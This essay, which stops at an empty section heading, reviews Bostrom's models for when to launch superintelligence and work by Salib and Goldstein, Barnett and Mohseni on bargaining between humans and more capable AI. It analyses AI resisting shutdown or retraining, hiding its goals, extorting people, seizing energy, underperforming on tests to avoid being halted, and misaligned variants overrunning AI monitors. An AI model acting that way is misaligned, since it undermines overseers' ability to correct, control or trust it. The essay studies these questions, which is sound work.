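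Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person who refuses to play stays healthy. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a heart patient's decision about bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, which adds up over months. Surgery carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but a patient who survives it may have many healthy years. In this comparison, heart disease stands for everything that already kills people, about 170,000 of them a day. Bostrom expects that a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases, reverse ageing and reduce other threats to humanity, such as war and engineered pandemics.

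Anyone who uses the roulette analogy judges the gamble against people's present health, as though it would last. Bostrom judges it against a projected baseline in which nearly everyone now alive dies within decades. He also adopts a person-affecting view, so he counts only what happens to existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, everyone's death rate falls permanently to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, or about 1,400 years in this case. If the launch fails, everyone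 dies at once.

Let *x* be the probability of failure. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people would give up. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Most of the tolerance for risk therefore comes from the assumed length of life after success.

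The general formula also takes account of how good life is. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the annual death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. A life without superintelligence is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and a life after success is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

| Quality of life after success | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk, 60 years |
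|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

These limits treat failure as instant death, with a value of zero. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance that its goals are wrong. But such a system could also keep people alive in conditions worse than death. If failure were as bad as success is good, the 97% limit would fall to about 49%.

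### Choosing the best date

Never launching is a weak rival, because people could also launch later. Bostrom therefore changes the comparison. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, while people go on dying of other causes. Suppose the risk of failure starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year, so that after *t* years it is *p* = *p*₀(1 − *g*)^*t*. People now alive can then expect, on average,

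*E*(*t*) = 40 × (1 − *s*) + *s* × (1 − *p*) × 1,400

more years. Here *s* = *e*^(−*t*/40) is the share of them who survive until the launch. The first term covers the years people live before the launch, and the second covers what they can expect afterwards. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives these averages:

| Starting risk | Never launch | Launch now | Launch at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
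| 20% | 40 years | 1,120 years | 1,121 years (after 8 months) |
| 50% | 40 years | 700 years | 910 years (after 9.4 years) |
| 80% | 40 years | 280 years | 818 years (after 13.8 years) |

At a starting risk of 80%, launching now is seven times better than never launching, so it easily passes the go/no-go test. But it is much worse than waiting about 14 years, which would nearly triple average life expectancy. Showing that superintelligence is better than none therefore does not establish whether to launch it this year.

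The best moment comes when the gain in safety from waiting a little longer no longer covers the cost in deaths. Setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero shows that this happens when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

The starting risk does not appear in this formula. It affects how long people have to wait, but not how safe the system should be when they launch it.

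| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but that is evidently a slip, since his formula gives the longer wait.

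The top row implies, counterintuitively, that people should launch sooner if researchers are bad at making AI safer, because a year's delay then reduces the risk very little. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, waiting a year reduces it to 49.5%, while 2.5% of the population dies. Rapid progress also favours an early launch, since the system soon becomes safe enough. The longest waits come when the risk is high and falls slowly, but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

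The assumption of 40 remaining years matters much more here than in the go/no-go model. If ordinary medical progress gave people 80 years instead, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall only from 97% to 94%. But with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when most of them could still expect to be alive. He models several such cases but does not estimate how likely they are. That is a serious gap, since AI short of superintelligence may speed up medical research, though he reasonably expects clinical trials to delay any large effect on death rates.

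### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then drops the assumption that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of remaining life expectancy are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

Discounting also lengthens the best wait, but if life after success is much better than life now, discounting can shorten it, because people want the better life to start soon. If life is twice as good after success, and the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%.

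Most people also seem to value extra years less the more they already have. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from research in health economics. The next table adds his assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
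|---|---|---|---|
| Simple timing model | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29.1 years |
| Plus life twice as good after success | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Plus diminishing returns | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes do not overturn the general pattern of modest delays. That conclusion is fair when safety improves by 10% a year or more. When it improves by 1% a year, the best choice ranges from launching now to waiting three decades, depending on assumptions that reasonable people disagree about. The allowance for caution is also fairly small. With an exponent of 0.74, a person would accept an even chance of immediate death if success multiplied the value of their remaining life by about 2.6. The research behind that exponent concerned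 ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value a thousand extra years.

### Moving fast and then pausing

In the models so far, someone could launch superintelligence today, and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom next divides the future into the time before developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

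Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk would be 50% if developers could launch it today. If that risk falls by 5% a year, it will be about 39% when AGI arrives. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, until the period of rapid progress ends, and reduces the risk to about 20%. If the starting risk were 5%, the best pause would be under four months, and if it were 95%, the best pause would be five years.

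Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can speed up the arrival of AGI. In the same scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best plan is to obtain AGI at once and still pause for 1.3 years before launch, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." People then get the benefits five years sooner but face a risk of about 26% at launch instead of 20%.

The case for hurrying depends heavily on a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives. Bostrom's reasons for expecting one are plausible, but his rates of progress are illustrative guesses. If safety instead improves at a steady 10% a year and the starting risk is 50%, the best launch date is 8.4 years away even if AGI already exists, so rushing to build AGI would gain nothing.

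A further model adds safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know the risk and starts by giving equal weight to seven possibilities from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If AGI is available from the start, the average risk at the first test is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, while a failure raises it to 64%. The best launch date therefore depends on the test results. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly, because good results make further waiting unnecessary.

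Bostrom warns that a real pause may go worse than a modelled one. It might come too early to be useful, move research to less careful countries or to the military, or become a permanent ban. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its own lead on extra precautions, but says such leads last only a few months. This is the one kind of delay Anthropic has promised under certain conditions. Governments could enforce longer pauses, but with a greater risk that AI is militarised or the pause never ends. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

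### Whose surgery is it?

A heart patient decides about their own life, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, and people's interests in the timing differ sharply. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting, then by Bostrom's formula someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about 4 months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years.

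Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour the young and a later launch, because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

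The argument from priority is weaker than it looks. Bostrom identifies the worse off mainly by how they would fare without superintelligence. If the launch fails, the people with the shortest lives will be the children it kills. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off would weigh those children's deaths most heavily, and so have a reason to wait.

Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the go/no-go model favours a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years, because average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. A defender can reply that the simple model measures average life expectancy and is not a complete moral theory, and that killing most people to benefit a few differs from running a risk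 that everyone shares. But the comparison shows that an average leaves out how the deaths and the extra years are distributed. The comparison is also awkward for anyone who cares about the future of humanity, because the surviving 3% could rebuild, whereas a shared disaster would leave nobody to do so.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects mainly on grounds of consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom's paper does not discuss this. He also objects that the analysis is mostly about people's well-being and ignores what they want. He suggests that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Replying that such people are confused about their own interests would be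 paternalistic, and Häggström rejects paternalism that might kill everyone.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised similar points in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, which include their children being happy, the world not ending, and living in a world they understand. He added that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences, because a social planner picks the date. Bostrom answered that a patient normally makes the final decision, that working out the trade-offs can inform it, and that the same analysis is useful whoever ought to decide about AI. He also said that concern for children roughly balances concern for ageing parents, and that AI could explain the world to people better than anyone does now. He thought that wanting the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis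 of how to minimise the risk of extinction.

His answer on consent is sound but limited. Estimating what an operation offers doesn't replace the patient's agreement, but it doesn't rule out asking for it either. His last answer is less convincing. Some people alive now want humanity to continue, so an analysis of what is good for existing people needs a reason to exclude that wish. It is uncertain how strong the wish is. Another participant in the discussion cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

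Even a moderate concern for humanity's survival would delay the best date considerably. With a 50% risk of extinction that falls by 10% a year, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 reduces average life expectancy from 910 years to 813 but also reduces the risk from 19% to 6%. People willing to give up about a tenth of their life expectancy for humanity's future would therefore wait roughly twice as long.

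### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. By Bostrom's account of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and they propose a treaty with no end date. They don't seem to want to give up superintelligence forever, since they suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity build it safely, presumably after a very long delay. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

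Much of this dispute is about the probability of disaster, and Bostrom's own models imply something close to a ban if one accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. At a starting risk of 99% and with no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years, or 97 years at a 3% discount rate. The wait becomes short only with fairly rapid progress, falling to 15.9 years if the risk drops by 10% a year. An advocate of a ban could therefore accept that 62 million deaths a year are a terrible consequence of waiting and still reject an early launch. The surgery analogy doesn't help much against someone who believes that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely.

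### Counting future generations

On an *impersonal view*, people who might live in the future also count, and there could be so many of them that their interests outweigh everyone else's. If humanity might otherwise have 10 trillion descendants, a year's delay that leads to 62 million deaths is worthwhile on a simple count of lives if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about six in a million. Bostrom has himself argued from this view that reducing the risk of extinction can justify very long delays. Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom now leaves this view out, and complains that the restriction lets him disown the paper's conclusions if anyone objects to them. Häggström writes that the prospect of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it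 makes sense to study one part of a complicated ethics at a time.

The baseline is still risky when future generations count, because humanity could also die out without superintelligence, through nuclear war or an engineered disease. The relevant harm from waiting is then the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, instead of the 2.5% of people who die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would end those other risks and that success is worth so much that anything before it hardly matters. The formula for the best launch date still applies, with the yearly extinction risk in place of *m*₀ and zero in place of *m*₁.

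| What counts as the cost of waiting | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait from 50%, with risk falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths, 2.5% a year | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Extinction from other causes, 1% a year | 8.7% | 17 years |
| Extinction from other causes, 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 38 years |

The two views therefore lead to very different dates unless humanity is in great danger without superintelligence. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk of catastrophe if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined.

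In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. This weakens the impersonal case for slowing technology in general. Their argument gives less support to a race for superintelligence, because their result concerns speeding up all sectors equally, and a race might speed up AI much more than the research that makes it safe.

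### The reversal test

Some resistance to Bostrom's argument may come from a preference for the way things are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect such a preference. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to reduce it, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on both sides of it. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

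The test works well on human lifespans. Someone who thinks it would be bad for people to live to 200 will almost certainly also think it would be bad for them to die at 40, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the lifespan that biology and present medicine allow were ideal. An objector might say that very long lives would entrench the powerful or make people bored, and the two sides can then debate whether that is true.

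The test works less well on the question of when to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares object to the present pace of AI development as well as to a faster one, so the test can't show that they favor the status quo. It is a better challenge to someone who opposes both speeding up and slowing down, or who wants AI to stay as capable as it is today. Even that person may have a good answer, because people have some experience of today's systems and can still switch them off, which may not be true of much more capable ones.

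A similar thought experiment presents ageing as a new disease. People have always lived for 1,400 years, but the disease will now kill them in about 40 years on average. Doctors have a treatment that they must give to everyone at once, with an 80% chance of curing them all and a 20% chance of killing them all. Someone who would approve this treatment but reject superintelligence at the same odds probably accepts deaths from old age because those deaths are familiar.

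Many people would also refuse the treatment, or insist on years of further research first. Bostrom and Ord acknowledged that the risks of a transition can justify keeping the status quo, and extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible risk. The test can't be used to determine the probability of disaster, how fast researchers can reduce it, or whether future generations count. Someone who refuses the treatment for the sake of future generations is therefore not necessarily biased towards the status quo.

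## Bargaining between humans and a more capable AI

Bostrom's calculations mostly sort launches into successes and failures, but an AI system that doesn't share people's goals might still find it worthwhile to make deals with them. Several writers hope that humans and AI will both gain from dealing with each other, as a shopkeeper and a customer do, because each will need something the other has. They hope this *mutualism*, the biological term for a relationship that benefits two species, could last even after AI had become far more capable.

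Much of the case for this hope is a comparison of trade with war. A deal can be better than war for both sides and still leave humans worse off than they were before AI existed.

### Trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that today's law pushes humans and capable AI systems towards conflict. The law treats an AI system as property, so a company that finds unwanted goals in its system will shut it down or retrain it, and a system capable of planning has a reason to resist. In Salib and Goldstein's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would prefer peace.

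A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, all of which companies already have. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, more than a surprise attack would bring. Attacking remains the best response to an attack, so each side still has to believe that the other means to trade.

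The calculation gives future deals the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting would only increase the number of deals required, but if each deal is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series never adds up to more than 5,000. With one deal a day, that is a discount rate of about 20% a year, so ordinary impatience wouldn't change the result. Expecting trade to end soon would matter more. An AI system that expected to have no use for humans after another 1,000 deals would gain only 3,000 from trading, and would do better to attack.

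Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AI systems have a reason to hide what they want if people can modify or delete them at any time. Barnett imagines a system of roughly human ability whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, people may shut it down, and then it gets no more. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly.

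One commenter on Barnett's essay replied that a negotiated settlement may just be extortion. An AI system that would profit from a pandemic could demand payment for not starting one, and then demand more. As war became easier for AI to wage and humans had less to offer, the terms would get worse, until AI offered people a painless death if they didn't resist. That offer would still be a Pareto improvement over a baseline of painful death.

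The terms of a peaceful settlement can vary widely. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from a war and humans 4%. Peace would still be possible, but humans would get between 4% and 24%.

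### Comparative advantage

Humans can keep trading only if they have something to sell. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that comparative advantage may ensure they do. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the idea with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she gains by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant needs a full hour. Similarly, an AI system that is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers. It could do the job better, but only by diverting chips from more valuable work.

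The argument depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI system that is short of chips can gain by hiring people. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve. On reposting the essay two years later, Smith stressed that well-paid work for everyone was possible, not certain, and in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) wrote that humanity's destiny was now mostly out of its hands. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the original essay, argues that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail in a world so unlike the one economists devised it for.

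Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good pay. If an hour on a chip is worth $5 to an AI system, and the system could do an hour of human work in six minutes, it will never pay a person more than 50 cents an hour. A more capable system might use its chips for more valuable work, which would raise this limit, or do the person's job with fewer chips, which would lower it. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which are still kept, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

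### A model with two baselines

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, compares a peaceful deal with life before AI instead of with war. Mutualism requires each side to do better than it would without any interaction. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if talks failed. For humans, that can be worse than no interaction, because a more capable AI may be able to take things from them.

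In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Each side's payoff is a number that measures how well it does.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Humans' share of the resources | Set by the bargain |
| *s* | Productivity of resources in human hands (1 before AI) | 4 |
| δ | Fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if talks fail | 0.5 |
| *x̄* | Share that keeps human labour and institutions working | 0.1 |
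| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help | Varies |
| *p* | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| κ | Capability: the AI's output per unit of resources | Varies |
| α | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to humans' payoff instead of its own output | 0 at first |
| γ | Fraction of its maximum output that the AI loses if talks fail | 0 at first |

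Humans' payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *sx* is their share of resources multiplied by productivity. The payoff rises with their share at a diminishing rate. Before AI, humans had all the resources at a productivity of 1, so their payoff was 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, humans need only a quarter of the resources for the same payoff. If talks fail, their payoff is half the pre-AI level, or about 0.32.

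If humans get *x*, the AI's output is κ(1 − *x*) when *x* is at least *x̄*, and θκ(1 − *x*) when it is less. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its output plus α times humans' payoff. If talks fail, the AI has all the resources but no human help. The two sides reach a Nash bargaining solution that gives more weight to the gains of the side with more bargaining power.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans and has nearly all the bargaining power. It will give them a tenth of the resources as long as its independence is below 0.9, because their help is then worth more to it than that tenth. The tenth is worth 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 0.33, to humans. They accept because this is slightly more than the 0.32 they would have without a deal. But it is little more than half of what they had before AI.

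### Dependence and bargaining power

The next table gives humans' payoff for several levels of independence, still with an AI that doesn't care about them.

| Independence (θ) | Largest share the AI could accept giving up | Payoff with equal bargaining power | Payoff if the AI has nearly all the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.49 | 0.33 |
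| 1 | None | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The AI will never give humans more than their help is worth to it, which is a fraction 1 − θ of the resources. Humans need a quarter of the resources to match their old payoff, so once the AI's independence, θ, reaches 0.75, no deal can leave both sides above their baselines. Below 0.75 such deals exist, but an AI with enough bargaining power won't agree to one. In the last column, even an AI that can produce nothing without humans gives them only enough to keep them working.

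Capability doesn't appear in the table because it doesn't change the share of output an AI will give up for human help. A system that is ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with and without that help. Mohseni expects capability to matter indirectly, by making AI more independent and increasing its bargaining power.

If several AI systems competed for human help, humans would be in a stronger position, because the bidding would raise what they receive to the full value of their help. At an independence of 0.5, humans would get half of the resources and a payoff of 0.86. At 0.9, they would get a tenth of the resources and their payoff would be back at 0.33.

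Some partnerships in nature have lasted despite great inequality. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they have survived inside larger cells for more than a billion years. Mohseni replies that the cells still need them and have taken over most of their genes. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done. Farm animals have lasted too, but farmers decide how they live and breed, and few people want that kind of partnership with AI.

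Humans could also get better terms if they were able to do damage. With γ above zero, a deal can match their old payoff only if the share they need is smaller than 1 − θ + γ. For a fully independent AI in the example, γ must exceed a quarter. If humans could destroy 3 units of output, that would be 30% of what an AI with a capability of 10 can produce, but only 3% at a capability of 100, so the threat would have to grow with the AI's capability. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI far more than people. Such a system could keep the peace, but an AI that gives humans a share only to avoid damage would be better off without them, so the relationship wouldn't be mutualism.

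### How much the AI has to care

When humans have no leverage left, they stay above their old payoff only if the AI cares about them. Letting humans have the share they need, which is 0.25 in the example, costs a fully independent AI 0.25κ of output and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. The AI gains from this only if it gives enough weight to the 0.63. Mohseni proves that, whatever the method of bargaining, alignment has to be at least

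0.25κ / (0.25κ + 0.63).

The requirement is 0.80 at a capability of 10 and 0.98 at a capability of 100. If the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, these figures rise to 0.87 and 0.99.

These figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, and there is no natural way to decide how many paperclips equal one unit of human well-being. If we multiplied every human payoff by ten, so that life before AI scored 6.3, the minimum required alignment would fall to 0.28 at a capability of 10 and 0.80 at a capability of 100, although nothing about the AI or the humans had changed. An alignment of 0.98 therefore doesn't mean that the AI is 98% of the way to being safe. Mohseni relies only on the trend that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, which holds in any fixed units.

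The trend requires what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources keeps becoming more valuable to it relative to its value to humans. Almost any open-ended goal gives an AI some use for more resources, but that doesn't show that their value to it keeps rising with its capability. An AI that wanted to finish one large project might soon have enough.

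Mohseni tested how much this assumption matters by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of the other parameters. With insatiable goals, 42% of the combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999. When the value of the AI's output didn't grow with capability, none required as much as 0.9. Trade alone was enough in 37% of combinations under either assumption. Some deal would have left both sides above their baselines in 62% of cases, so in many of them humans fell below theirs because of the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

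### Promises from a growing power

Humans might accept a good deal today and find in ten years that the AI no longer needs to honour it. If the AI in the example has a capability of 10, an independence of 0.5 and equal bargaining power, humans get 0.65 and the AI produces 7.4. Humans can halt development at that point, or let the AI reach a capability of 100, full independence and nearly all the bargaining power.

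| Outcome | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development | 0.65 | 7.4 |
| Continue without a binding promise | 0.32 | 100 |
| Continue with a binding promise of 30% of the resources | 0.70 | 70 |

Both sides would rather see the promise kept than AI development halted. But once the AI is powerful, it will do better by breaking the promise. Humans can foresee this, so they halt development. Political scientists explain some wars similarly, arguing that a declining state may attack because it can't trust a rising rival to keep today's terms. Mohseni concludes that anything meant to bind AI should be in place while humans can still halt its development. It would have to hold against an AI that may later be able to outthink its enforcers.

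Enough alignment would also solve the problem, but a moderate amount can make it worse, because a fairly well-aligned AI gives humans a better deal at first, so they have more to lose by continuing. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans halt at a loss to both sides in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI has no alignment, and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8. The share falls to 43% at 0.99 and is zero from 0.998.

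Humans also need to know when to halt an AI system. If they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, then to avoid being halted, such a system has a reason to do badly in tests, even if it is aligned. Under Mohseni's assumptions, every highly capable system hides its ability if it loses little enough by doing so and such systems are not too common. Poor test results are then weak evidence about capability, and catching a system hiding its ability doesn't show that it is misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

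### Which humans and which AI

Most of the model treats humanity as one party, which overstates its bargaining power. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, the AI will deal with whichever asks for the least, and the groups will undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI needs the input. A group has leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere.

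In another of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of people controls the supply of computing and the AI has a capability of 100. The elite needs no alignment to stay above its old payoff until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The majority needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5 and 0.96 when it is 0.9. Most of this gap comes from the assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more if talks fail. If the majority had the elite's figures for both, it would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The result on undercutting gives the first assumption some support, since one worker can usually replace another. A union or a government that bargained for everyone might therefore close much of the gap.

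AI would not be a single party either. Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and Mohseni assumes that the variants that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned variants give humans 25% of their resources and misaligned ones give nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40% of their resources, the average penalty is 20%, which is less than the 25% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants still spread. Taking 60% would raise the average penalty to 30% and stop them. But if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, fewer of them will do their job as misalignment spreads. Even with the 60% penalty, misaligned variants then take over once they make up more than a sixth of the population.

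This result is only as reliable as the assumption about what spreads. Developers now decide which systems to copy, and they may prefer ones that serve their customers well. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a system as one form of penalty, so the model can include this kind of selection. The effect of that selection then depends partly on whether developers can tell which systems are misaligned.

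### Replies to the model

A natural reply is that an AI with no use for humans may leave them alone. Mohseni reads Barnett as arguing that such an AI has less reason to harm them. In the model, this means setting δ to zero, so humans keep their 0.63 even if talks fail. Mohseni accepts this. Mutualism would have ended, but nobody would be worse off than before AI. However, δ could be above zero even without a war, because AI could outbid people for land and energy.

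The model also understates what the AI stands to lose if talks fail. In the example, the AI can then use all the resources, yet humans keep half of their old payoff, which they couldn't do without any resources. At their old productivity, they would need 38% of the resources. If the AI had only the other 62%, even a fully independent AI with no concern for humans could gain from a deal, and with equal bargaining power humans would get about 0.58 instead of 0.32. Mohseni's γ can represent this, but it is zero in most of the results. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would still push humans down to 0.32, so the correction helps humans only if they keep some bargaining power.

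The assumption that AI will become independent may also be wrong. Robots would have to build and maintain the whole supply chain for computing, from mines to chip factories, and economic growth might keep creating new tasks for people. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems would tell people what work they wanted to buy and might invest in technology that made people better at it. If this continued, AI might not become independent enough for trade to fail. That alone would not protect humans from an AI with much more bargaining power.

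Others expect growth to reduce the share of resources needed to support humans. If humans' resources became 40 times as productive instead of four times, they would need only 2.5% of those resources to match their old payoff. The minimum alignment at a capability of 100 would then be 0.80 instead of 0.98, the same as it was at a capability of 10. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI must be almost perfectly aligned, but an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them would still have no reason to leave them that 2.5%. Mohseni adds that people need some land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only so far.

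The remaining hope is law. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, argues that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own. Salib and Goldstein would pair AI's rights with duties. Laws could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence, and could require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped a system escape control, because the violation may do no harm at first. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any general right to privacy or to copy or improve themselves.

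These rules could slow the changes that weaken humans' position. But Salib and Goldstein don't claim that rights would restrain an AI that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing, or one that gained nothing from trade. Mohseni objects that someone has to enforce the law once humans can't. If other AI systems do it, humans depend on how much those systems care. If the AI restrains itself, that restraint is a kind of alignment. A defender of law could answer that AI systems might want secure property for their own sake, because each will one day be weaker than its successors. That would give them a reason to respect ownership in general, but they could agree to protect each other's property and leave humans out.

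For the case where AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, Mohseni applies the same model to the people who control it. Alignment then represents how much those people care about everyone else.

### The pre-AI world as a standard

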